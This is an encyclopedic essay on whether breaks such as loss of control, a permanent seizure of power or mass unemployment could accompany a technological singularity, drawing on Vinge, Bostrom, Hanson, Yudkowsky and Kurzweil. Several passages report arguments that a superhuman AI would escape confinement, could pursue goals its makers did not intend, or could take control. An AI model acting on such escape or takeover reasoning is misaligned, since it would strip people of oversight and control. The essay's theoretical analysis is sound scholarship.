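# Whether other singularities could accompany a technological singularity

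## What a second singularity would be

A technological singularity is a rapid, self-feeding rise in the intelligence of machines, or of humans enhanced by technology, that ends human affairs as people know them. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science fiction writers developed the idea in the decades after the Second World War. Most writing about it asks whether it is possible and when it might come. Less of it asks about a second singularity, which would be an abrupt and hard-to-reverse break in something other than technology, before, during or after the technological one. For example, people might lose control of the machines, or of the institutions that the machines run. A few people might gain lasting power over everyone else. Most people might no longer be able to live by working. The mere expectation of a technological singularity might also upset a society before any machine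 did.

The question is harder to answer because writers have used "singularity" to mean the rise in intelligence, its effects on society, or the resulting difficulty of predicting the future.

### Where the word comes from

The oldest relevant use is by James Clerk Maxwell, the physicist known for his equations of electricity and magnetism. In an essay on determinism and free will, delivered at Cambridge in February 1873, he distinguished stable conditions from unstable ones. An infinitely small change to a stable condition makes only an infinitely small difference later, but in an unstable condition it can make a finite difference in a finite time, so anyone with only approximate knowledge of the present cannot predict what will happen. Maxwell called the places where this occurs "singular points". His examples include a rock loosened by frost on a mountainside, a spark that sets a forest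 alight, and "the little word which sets the world a fighting".

Maxwell thought such points were isolated. He wrote that they make up no appreciable part of a person's life, so people can often predict human conduct, especially that of crowds. The loss of foresight is also brief, since an observer who sees which valley the rock has fallen into can predict its path again from there. This loss comes from poor measurement of the present, whereas later writers would attribute unpredictability to the superior minds of the future.

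The word next appears in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Many later writers print this sentence as von Neumann's own words, but Ulam was summarizing a conversation and put no quotation marks around it, though he did around the remark just before it. (In the mathematics of complex functions, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value. It is unclear whether either man intended the allusion.) Ulam did not mention thinking machines in the sentence, and he combined the pace of technology with the way people live, which a question about second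 singularities has to separate.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, connected the idea of a singularity to machines. *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter in a book by the futurist group Transpolitica, reprints passages from his 1983 essay for the magazine *Omni*. Vinge argued that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the space-time at the centre of a black hole. He complained, partly as a writer, that nobody could write a realistic story about an interstellar future any more.

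Ten years later, Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, put the idea in the form that most people encountered. It listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge believed that von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge held that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He took the mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which machines able to design better machines leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was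 docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote him often omit this condition, which concerns control rather than intelligence.

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, gave two reasons for using the word "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, and nothing there has to become infinite. For example, the graph of the absolute value of a number is a V, with a slope of −1 on the left and +1 on the right. It has no slope at the bottom, although every value stays finite. In physics, the word suggested to Vinge a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. The objection that a technological singularity is impossible because nothing in nature goes to infinity therefore does not apply to his use of the word. Vinge does not mention Maxwell in his explanation. Transpolitica treats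 Maxwell as a forerunner, and the two men's ideas are similar, but Vinge probably did not get his from Maxwell.

### What people have meant by it

By the late 1990s, even sympathetic readers were unsure what they were being asked to believe about the singularity. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) tried to clarify the idea by inviting 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and an open argument followed for two weeks on a mailing list.

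The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen, replied that the word stood for at least three claims, which he named Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Verticality is the claim that technological development will at some point become so fast that a graph of it climbs almost straight up. Superintelligence is the claim that minds far beyond human ones will exist. That August, Bostrom (1998) had defined such a mind in *FAQ* as one that greatly outperforms the best human brains "in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. Unpredictability is the claim that nobody can know what comes afterwards, however hard they try.

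Rapid progress, superintelligence and an unpredictable future need not occur together. Bostrom expected that mature nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, would make progress very fast by the standards of the day even without superintelligence. He also asked whether, if progress becomes extremely fast and superintelligence arrives but the future stays fairly predictable, the singularity has failed to happen or has happened and Vinge was wrong about its nature. This is, as Bostrom said, a purely verbal question, but people who answer it differently will misunderstand one another.

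Vinge (1998) answered in *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list, by reducing his point to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for a few more years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He regarded verticality as a likely side effect. Hal Finney's message to the list, included in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), quotes Vinge's reasoning that people are building devices that run simulations faster than brains can, and that the speed-up will look vertical from the human side. On this account, how abrupt a change is depends on who has to keep up with it.

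Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, divided the field another way in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He described three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

- **Accelerating Change.** The core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which people can read off when new technologies will arrive. Yudkowsky's leading example of an advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil.
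- **Event Horizon.** The core claim is that minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind, and far stranger than a future full of gadgets. The strong claim is that nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own, just as nobody can tell where a chess computer will move without playing at its level, and so the future past that point is absolutely unpredictable. This is Vinge's school.
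- **Intelligence Explosion.** The core claim is that minds which improve minds close a loop. The strong claim is that the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off more than one further improvement of similar size, until superintelligence appears. Yudkowsky put Good and himself here.

The core claims support one another, since change can speed up, smarter minds can make the world stranger, and smarter minds can build still smarter ones, all in the same future. The strong claims, however, cannot all be true. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A forecaster who extends it past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the computers of 2099 contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, because she is predicting a future that the claim holds to be unpredictable. She also contradicts the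 strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because minds running at the speed of transistors would make progress faster than the old curve. Yudkowsky spelled out only those two conflicts, but the strong Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion claims seem to conflict with each other as well. Predicting that an explosion will end in superintelligence, and stop only at physical limits, is a definite prediction about that same future.

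Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* gives a longer list, with nine meanings in use. They range from accelerating change to progress that becomes infinite in finite time, which few people if any think plausible. Most of the nine describe technology or minds, and one, the prediction horizon, describes what observers can know. Two are more useful for thinking about a second singularity, because they describe how a society is organised and don't require a machine smarter than humans. A phase transition is a shift to new forms of organisation, as when separate systems merge under a new level of control. In a complexity disaster, a system grows more interconnected, which increases its benefits but makes it less stable, until it reaches a crisis after which it has to behave differently.

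Sandberg also complained that writers mix together elements that will likely occur in parallel but do not have to. The question of second singularities starts from this complaint.

*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) suggests that careful accounts of the singularity have acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in common. Eden distinguishes, however, between superintelligent machines, which writers tend to treat as a threat, and superintelligent enhanced humans, whom they tend to treat as a triumph. The distinction also matters for a second singularity. A world of enhanced humans has less reason to fear losing control of machines, and perhaps more reason to fear a permanent division between the enhanced and everyone else.

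Eden's middle term, discontinuity, is the contested one. He cites the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no break, because on a cosmic scale this step need not be more important than earlier ones. That may well be right for a cosmologist, but a parliament works on a shorter timescale, so anyone defining a break has to specify whose timescale counts.

### Three tests

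A change counts as a second singularity if it passes three tests:

1. It concerns a different variable from machine capability.
2. It is abrupt compared with the time that institutions need to respond.
3. It is hard to reverse.

A second singularity must involve a different variable from the technological one, or the same event would be counted twice. The variable could be who can stop an AI system, who rules, how people get an income, or whether a society holds together. Faster chips, smarter machines and observers' inability to see ahead are all part of the technological singularity itself. The distinction is awkward because a technological singularity by definition ends human affairs as people know them, so something besides the machines is bound to change. But the definition doesn't specify which variable changes, how quickly, or whether anyone could reverse the change, and people disagree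 on these points.

Whether a change is abrupt depends on how fast it happens relative to how fast institutions can respond. Ten years is a long time for a software company but a short one for a pension system, a constitution or a treaty. Takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, is called hard if it takes days or months (Vinge, in his 2005 talk, suggested perhaps less than 100 hours) and soft if it takes years or decades. A hard takeoff would happen faster than any institution could respond. A soft one could still be too fast for most of them, so a slow technological singularity does not rule out an abrupt break elsewhere. The hardest case to classify is gradual disempowerment, a loss of control by small steps as economies, states and cultures come to need people less. It counts as abrupt only if institutions respond even more slowly than it unfolds.

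The third test is lock-in, meaning a state of affairs that is very hard, though not necessarily impossible, to reverse. A recession is painful but fails this test, because economies recover from it by ordinary means.

The outbreak of war in 1914 passes all three tests. The variable was political order. Diplomats had about a month between the assassination at Sarajevo and the first declaration of war, much less time than they needed. According to Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, who grew up in Budapest, the war shattered the existing economic and social patterns, and the city went from second capital of an empire to main town of a small country. The empire was never restored. The war accompanied no technological singularity, so it was not a second singularity in the full sense, but it shows that breaks of the required size and speed happen.

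The shift to digital photography does not qualify as a second singularity. Transpolitica reports that Singularity University, which has run courses on fast-improving technologies since 2008, uses the word "singularity" for roughly this sort of event, in which a new technology overtakes an old one sooner than most people expected. The shift fails the first test because it mainly changed a technical capability. It does little better on the second because, although it ruined firms and put people out of work, courts and labour markets had long experience of failing firms, and nobody had to redesign them. For a film manufacturer the break was abrupt and final, but the tests apply at the scale of a society.

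### How a second break can relate to the first

In the simplest case, the second break follows from the technological one. Transpolitica quotes a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Here the rise in capability causes the loss of control, so preventing the rise would also prevent the loss.

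The two singularities may instead share a cause. Vinge argued in 1993 that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military and even artistic advantage that banning it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. In 2005 he imagined a hard takeoff as the climax of a military arms race. An arms race could lead to both a superintelligence and a war without either causing the other. In that case, preventing the superintelligence would not end the rivalry or the danger of war.

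The second break may also come before the first. Vinge expected symptoms on the way to the singularity, including the automation of increasingly high-level jobs until true technological unemployment arrived. Machines well short of superintelligence could cause that unemployment, so this kind of break could happen even if the singularity never does. It could also prevent the singularity. Transpolitica points out that technical progress depends on a society stable enough to support it, and an early upheaval might halt the research.

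Vinge's position, in its strong form, is that people cannot foresee events beyond the arrival of superhuman minds, which would include any second singularity that followed. Kurzweil holds that the change follows curves regular enough to chart in advance. Some expect people to lose the ability to correct, stop or direct AI systems, or the institutions those systems run. Others worry more about which people end up in charge. The extreme case is what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top that no rival can displace. Calum Chace, a writer on AI, expects an economic singularity, the point at which most people can no longer earn a living by working. Petr Jedlička describes a social singularity, a break caused by the expectation of a technological singularity, whether or not the technology arrives.

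## The view that nothing can be foreseen past superhuman intelligence

If Vinge's strong claim is right, most questions about a second singularity cannot be answered. People could still argue about upheavals on the way to superhuman intelligence, but they could only guess at what would arrive with it or afterwards, including any other singularities.

### Vinge's argument

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a version of his paper for the NASA symposium, spread the argument over several pages. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

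1. Progress comes from minds. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because they have to try things out in the world. Humans can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster.
2. Technology will probably produce minds greater than human ones.
3. Those minds will then drive progress, which will include making still greater minds, in still less time.
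4. Lesser minds cannot model greater ones.
5. So people cannot work out in advance what a world run by greater minds will be like.

Unpredictability depends mostly on the fourth step, which Vinge supported by distinguishing two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would do about 2,700 years of human thinking in a day. People could not keep up with it, but a human with enough time could have the same thoughts.

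Strong superhumanity would be more than a human-level mind running faster. Vinge found it hard to say what the difference would be, but he asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years, would arrive at a single human insight. Presumably it would not. If some minds stand to humans as humans stand to dogs, then human forecasters are in the dog's position, and more time or effort will not give them those minds' insights.

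The dog example shows that a mind can lack something that speed cannot supply. The argument also depends on humans lacking something of this kind, which the example does not show.

Vinge's other evidence came from science fiction writing. He reported that "hard" science fiction writers, who try to write specific stories about all that technology may do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article discussed below, opens with his recollection of an early encounter with this problem, when he tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

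Campbell was probably right, but a novelist has to supply what the superhuman character thinks and says next, whereas a forecaster may only need to know how things turn out.

### What the same essay forecasts

Although Vinge's essay is about an unknowable future, it contains many predictions. Besides technological unemployment, he expected ideas to spread ever faster. He described the singularity as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He feared that amplifying the intelligence of individual humans would create "a rather sinister elite", since evolution has taught people to treat competition as deadly. He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility. He also cited a remark by Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, that governments with such powerful technology might decide they no longer needed citizens.

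Vinge thought extinction might not be the scariest outcome. A posthuman world would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, as components of larger systems. Some might only process signals. Others might be very humanlike, but so single-mindedly dedicated that they would have been put in a mental hospital in 1993.

Unemployment and the faster spread of ideas would come before superhuman intelligence, so predicting them is consistent with the argument. Extinction and unwanted citizens would come after it. Vinge's wording is mostly cautious enough that he could say he was only listing possibilities there, without attaching probabilities to them. But he also argued that nobody could confine a superhuman mind for long, and that building strict rules into such a mind would make it less able than an unrestricted one, so human competition would favour the more dangerous design. Those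 are reasons to expect people to lose control, and they hold only if something can be known about superhuman minds.

He said the "best guesses" about the later world would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, and he even described it. Strongly superhuman minds would exchange information far faster than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and their self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He concluded that the new era would not fit the usual frame of good and evil, which assumes separate, unchanging minds connected only by narrow links.

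Vinge also wanted people to act. He thought the singularity would happen if it was possible, but he wrote that "we are the initiators" and compared the situation to starting an avalanche. People have some freedom to choose the initial conditions and so make the outcome less bad. Choosing well requires some idea of what different conditions would lead to, and Vinge admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

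### The objections of 1998

In the debate that Hanson organised, Bostrom identified three claims in the word "singularity" and thought that one of them, unpredictability, should not be part of its definition. Anyone who believed that claim would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not anticipate how any present action would affect the later world.

This shows a drawback of believing the claim, but not that the claim is false, since the future might really be beyond anyone's power to steer. Bostrom's better argument was to make some predictions. He expected a superintelligence to start colonising space in a sphere that expanded at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also expected that if several independent superintelligences competed, economic rationality would make parts of their behaviour predictable.

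His most ambitious suggestion was the track hypothesis. People will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence its values. It will be very able to shape the world to fit those values. It will also keep them, because any tendency of clever enough beings to revolt and choose a worthier purpose is at most a fact about human psychology. A forecaster should therefore find out what values the most influential people are likely to hold at the time. Each plausible value defines an attractor, a state of the world in which that value is realized as fully as possible. Once events are on the track to one of these states, they continue until they reach it.

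Bostrom thought people might be able to predict much of what posthumans would do and still find the future hard to picture. It might be hard to calculate which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, and harder to imagine how that pleasure would feel. In that sense, posthumans could be as far beyond people as people are beyond goldfish.

The hypothesis is weakest in assuming that the machine will share its makers' values. Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might end up with values nobody intended, but he treated this as the result of a serious mistake. He gave the example of a mind whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, and said it was hard to see why anybody would build one. If such mistakes are easy to make, a superintelligence could pursue a goal that nobody wanted, and studying its makers' values would not reveal what the future holds. The hypothesis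 also works best if one set of values prevails completely. If both assumptions hold, the hypothesis itself implies a second singularity, because whoever set the values would have permanently determined the world's future.

Hanson disputed the fourth step of Vinge's argument. He thought the comparison with goldfish ranks all minds on a single scale and assumes that none can understand those far above it. But goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of abstract understanding. Humans have general language and several sciences devoted to minds. Even a very stupid computer program can deal with almost anything explained to it in enough detail, and groups of people already manage systems that no member could grasp alone. Understanding the most competitive new minds might take concepts that nobody has yet developed, but Hanson saw little reason to think humans could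 not develop or learn them. He concluded that the future gradually becomes harder to foresee the further ahead people look, as it always has, and that new kinds of mind may make this somewhat harder without setting a point past which nothing can be foreseen.

Hanson (1998) had made the point more sharply in *Incomprehensible Minds* in July, before the organised debate began. He wrote that the picture of a superintelligence as incomprehensible to people as people are to ants "suggests a terrible failing of our sciences of mind". He was answering Damien Sullivan, who suspected believers in such minds of inconsistency. They use the Church–Turing thesis to argue that a machine can think, then assume that the machine will do something no general-purpose computer could do. The thesis says roughly that one simple kind of general-purpose computer can carry out any step-by-step calculation. A patient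 person with enough paper can imitate such a computer, so nothing the machine does should be beyond human understanding in principle.

Being able to follow a superintelligence's reasoning in principle may not be enough to make useful forecasts, though. Someone who needed ten thousand years of pencil work to follow that reasoning could not use it to prepare for next year. Sullivan did accept that some things might move too fast to follow. Hanson's version of the argument is stronger because it requires only general knowledge of how minds work. But general knowledge is often not enough to make specific forecasts. Geologists understand earthquakes fairly well but cannot predict when the next one will happen.

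Hanson also made Vinge sound slightly more absolute than he had been. He combined two of Vinge's phrases, so that the singularity creates the "opaque wall" beyond which things are "completely unknowable". In the 1993 essay, Vinge described the wall as something writers felt. The second phrase comes from his interview with Kelly (1995), *Singular Visionary*, where he said it outright and gave it as his reason for using the word "singularity". Hanson's reading was therefore fair on the main point, but it was less fair about aliens. He wrote that Vinge asserted the universe looks dead only because advanced civilisations are too weird to interact with. Vinge had told Kelly that the singularity "may explain" the silence and that this theory had gained weight in his mind. By 1998, Vinge thought self-destruction explained it better.

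Finney examined the comparison between humans facing superintelligences and lower animals facing humans. Insects probably understand nothing, so it is odd to say that they fail to understand humans. But evolution has given them something like a model of the world, which lets them find food and avoid danger. The fair test is whether that model works on humans at its own level of detail, and it often does. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people trying to catch them, and lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive around people. By analogy, humans might draw a few simple and correct conclusions about superintelligences without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

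This is a good reply to the claim that lesser minds can know nothing about greater ones, but it does little to reassure anyone worried about sudden breaks. A butterfly's model accounts for the approach of a large animal, but not for insecticide or a plan to build a road through the meadow. The butterfly's predictions work until humans do something new on a large scale, and a second singularity would be that kind of event.

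Dan Clemmensen, a participant in the July exchange, went further than Vinge. He held that nobody could assign a probability to any action a superintelligence might take, unless physics ruled it out. Hanson (1998) asked whether he meant anything more than that he himself had not yet thought of a way. Most people cannot think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but physicists can do it. This reply shifts the burden of proof, although physicists had a theory of black holes to consult, as Clemmensen more or less pointed out.

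### How far Vinge gave way

Vinge replied to each commentator. He found it interesting that they mostly attacked unknowability, whereas people in his earlier conversations had mostly doubted that machines could equal human minds at all. He still found the "mild form of the claim", that progress would become different in kind and less knowable, very credible. He also still supported the strong version, but on intuition. He had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and over the previous five or ten years a "level-headed view of superhumanity" like Hanson's had seemed increasingly plausible to him.

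Vinge described one such being. Much human thought, including a good deal of creativity, is not conscious. A superhuman mind might have a conscious part not much deeper than a person's, supported by a vastly larger unconscious part that collected and correlated information for it. From outside, it would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. He called this "fairly imaginable", so he did not think all superhuman minds would be completely unknowable.

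He also said he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the takeoff is soft "it is a matter of life and death that we do so". He thereby conceded most of Bostrom's point, since speculation can save lives only if some of it has a chance of being right.

Vinge had by then mostly satisfied Hanson that he did not literally mean "unknowable", although Hanson could not see why he still liked the word. Hanson then turned to timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that their descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years, but Vinge was suggesting that something comparable would happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson wanted to see the analysis behind this. He did not get it, and nine days later he gave up, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The complaint was impatient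 but had a point, because the mild form of Vinge's claim is a reason for forecasters to be less confident but no longer a reason to stop forecasting.

The debate also covered the word "singularity" itself. Michael Lorrey suggested that a singularity is really a horizon, which recedes as people approach it. Someone with amplified intelligence would see further, so she would never reach a point beyond which she could foresee nothing. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would properly regard it as a horizon, but he still preferred "singularity", partly because of the size of the change. He thought people's ordinary flexibility had been enough to carry them past earlier technological horizons, but that the coming change would probably be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

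His other reason concerned identity. Talk of a horizon implies that the traveller who arrives is the one who set out. A fertilised egg becomes a child, and in a sense the child is the egg enhanced, but nobody would say the egg now sees further. If minds can merge, split and change size, "we" may not be the ones who go on to something better.

If Lorrey was right about enhanced people, how far someone can foresee depends on whether they are enhanced. Enhanced people might cope easily with the change while everyone else faced Vinge's wall of unpredictability. That would seriously divide people, so even the claim about unpredictability implies something definite about society.

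Vinge later moved away from the mild form. In a 2008 interview with Orban, included in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he held more strongly than most people that we cannot see beyond the event, and he repeated his goldfish comparison. He told another interviewer, Blaschke, that the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side".

Vinge was consistently willing to forecast the approach to the singularity. In 1998 he recommended writing several incompatible scenarios and asking what early symptoms would tell them apart. In the scenario where the singularity never comes, large improvements in hardware yield only small improvements in what software can do, and big systems keep failing. He would bet on that scenario if software remained conventional, deterministic engineering. He considered the singularity more likely if developers of the largest systems turned to methods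 that resemble biology, trading some predictability for performance. He also thought something like a "third world" might spread through every country, perhaps city block by city block, with acute social strain. So even on Vinge's view, a second singularity could be forecast if it came before the technological one.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

The chess computer in Yudkowsky's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The essay's point that its moves were unpredictable is sound, because anyone who could predict them could play them. But it does not follow that nothing can be foreseen past superhuman intelligence, and Yudkowsky's other writing explains why.

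His essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. A weak player trying to predict the next move can only guess the best move she can find, so her guess is the same whichever of them is to play. Her belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't change her forecast of any move, though it greatly changes her forecast of the result.

The same thing happens when a friend drives you to the airport through a city you do not know. You can be nearly certain where the car will end up, even though you cannot predict which way he will turn at any junction. You do not need to know where the journey starts, only that he wants you to catch your flight, plans well enough to get you there, and knows the roads.

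*Vingean uncertainty*, a later article by Yudkowsky, describes this state of mind, in which people grow less confident of an agent's exact actions and more confident of where those actions will lead. The article uses a thought experiment to show how much these two kinds of confidence can differ. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you know nothing about chess, so you give each move a 5% chance. Your forecast is uninformative but well calibrated, meaning that things you call 5% likely happen about 5% of the time. A second program, RandomBlue, picks each move at random from your forecast. You have identical expectations for the two programs' moves at every turn. If each made 40 moves with 20 options every time, your chance of guessing the whole sequence would be about 1 in 10<sup>52</sup> in either case. Yet you should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

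If RandomBlue plays a move that looks poor to you, the random draw has probably produced a bad move and reduced its chances of winning. The same move from Deep Blue is probably better than it looks, so your own chances have got worse.

A reasoner with unlimited computing power could not hold these beliefs together, because she could trace every line of play, and her beliefs about the moves would fix her belief about the result. Ordinary people can, because they know that Deep Blue is trying to win and is good at it but cannot work out its moves from this.

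The impossibility that Vinge's admirers point to is real but narrow. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives. The proof leaves open whether people can predict that the system will achieve them.

Vinge reasoned this way in 1993 when he argued against confining a superhuman intelligence. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over years of the prisoner's time, he wrote, there is little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. His argument forecasts a second singularity, a loss of control, and assumes that the prisoner wants to leave. Because the forecast doesn't depend on how the prisoner escapes, it survives the objection that nobody can predict a superhuman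 mind's moves.

The people who build the system may be best placed to make such forecasts. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it chose them, so they had good reason to believe that it would try to win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that a machine designing another machine has to approve its successor without knowing exactly what the successor will perceive, think or do, and so has to rely on more abstract reasons for trust. Human designers of a superintelligence would be in the same position, which gives some support to Bostrom's view that the priority is to get its values right.

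### Unknown goals and rival minds

The forecasts of who wins and where the car goes depend on knowing what the agent wants. If the friend driving you had secretly arranged a party for you across the city, his skill as a driver would make you less likely to reach the airport. A forecaster who is certain of a superintelligence's ability but mistaken about its goals will be confidently wrong.

Some predictions may be possible even without knowing a superintelligence's goals. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of finding a huge alien machine. Superconducting cables would suggest that it moves electrical energy efficiently, even if the energy's purpose were unknown. Since energy is useful for so many purposes, a forecaster might expect a superintelligence to gather a great deal of it. This supports a worry about competition for resources, but it doesn't show whether people would be pushed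 aside, looked after or ignored. Michael Nielsen, one of the commentators in 1998, pointed out that humans and bacteria can both be said to dominate the earth because they occupy different niches. Vinge found the comparison plausible enough to suggest that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do in a game, but knows that it will not knock over the board. The rules of chess limit how the program can surprise the novice, and they define in advance what counts as winning. A superintelligence acting in the world would be limited only by the laws of physics. Those laws exclude some things, as Nielsen argued and Vinge accepted, but they leave a great many ways in which it could surprise people.

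Even a correct forecast of the outcome of a takeoff may leave out what people most want to know, because they will have to live through the takeoff itself. Someone who knew for certain that a superintelligence would end disease could not deduce from this whether wages, elections or national borders would survive the process. Many of the breaks that might accompany a technological singularity are like the moves in a chess game rather than its result, so the chess argument does not help predict them. Vinge's caution seems right here.

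Several superintelligences with different goals would be harder to predict than one. The weak player's forecast about Kasparov and Mr. G works because one of them is clearly stronger. If they were equals, she would still know what each player wanted but have no idea who would win. Rivals outside chess can also bargain, change sides or destroy the thing they are fighting over. Bostrom's appeal to economic rationality may show roughly how such agents would behave, but not what would result from their interactions. In his 1998 replies, Vinge imagined two states racing to build a military superintelligence, each convinced that whoever got there first would win permanently. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and in the final hours of the race both take very big chances. Vinge thought this might be "a real extinction event". Both sides' goals are completely clear in the story,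 and neither wants that result.

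## Kurzweil's view that the change can be charted, and the record of such forecasts

Ray Kurzweil came to think in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, even when the engineers get them to work. So he began studying trends in technology, built models of how computing, memory and communications would improve, and used them to design products for the machines of a few years later. He then applied the method to the future of intelligence. Vinge thought people could predict little about what happens after superhuman minds arrive, whereas Kurzweil thinks they can use a curve to predict when those minds will arrive and can say something useful about what follows.

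### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that every evolutionary process, biological or technological, speeds up because each stage provides the methods for creating the next. For example, engineers use this year's computers to design the next generation of computers. In a second feedback loop, people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself rises.

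The two quantities in his simplest model are V, the computing power a fixed sum buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers.

V = c₁W  and  dW/dt = c₂V

More knowledge leads to better computers, which add to knowledge faster. Together, the equations imply that knowledge grows in proportion to its own size, or exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, progress becomes faster than exponential.

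Each technique follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. Kurzweil claims that engineers switch to a new technique as the old one runs out, so that a series of S-curves joins up into one exponential. His best evidence is a plot of how much speed $1,000 bought in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They run from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Speed for the money doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moore's Law covers only the last of these five techniques. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

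Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, extended the pattern to the history of life. He plotted milestones from the first cells to the World Wide Web against the time until the next milestone, and on logarithmic scales they fall roughly on a straight line. He combined fifteen lists of events from different sources to show that the line did not depend on his own choice of events. This is weaker evidence than the computing data, because people living now may all remember recent events best, and pooling their lists would not remove that shared bias. The physicist Theodore Modis grouped the events into 28 clusters, and Kurzweil cites the result as showing the same progression. But Sandberg lists Modis among those who expect growth to follow a single S-curve, with the singularity as the point where change begins to slow. The first half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so the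 same data can support both views.

Kurzweil estimates that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. By that reckoning, the progress made in the twentieth century equals about 20 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and the progress made in the twenty-first will equal about 20,000 years at that rate. He thinks most forecasters miss this because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, so they assume the current pace will continue.

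### From the curve to the dates

To get dates, Kurzweil estimated the brain's power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. On his 2001 curve, $1,000 buys that much computing around 2023, and as much as all human brains together around 2049. Kurzweil calculated that even if the brain were a thousand times more complex than he estimated, the date would be only about 9 years later, and if it were a billion times more complex, about 24 years later.

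He treated software as a separate problem, which researchers would solve by scanning the brain in ever finer detail and copying its methods. He expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, by the end of that decade, and usually gives the date as 2029. He puts the Singularity at 2045. The sixteen-year gap makes his forecast a soft takeoff, although he says the growth will look almost vertical to people who have not enhanced themselves.

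His calculation about errors protects the dates against mistakes about hardware but not software. Transpolitica objects that software breakthroughs do not follow any simple exponential curve. Neural networks were a fringe activity within AI until about 2012, when they suddenly began to outperform everything else.

In the 1980s, Kurzweil ended a book at the point where machine intelligence matches human intelligence, because he found it hard to see further. By 2005 he called seeing past that point "difficult, although not impossible". The epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* compares the problem to that of black holes, which physicists draw conclusions about without having been inside one. The comparison makes such forecasts look better founded than they are, because physicists can reason from a well-tested theory of gravity, while nobody has a comparable theory of societies that contain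 superhuman minds.

### Why he expects no handover

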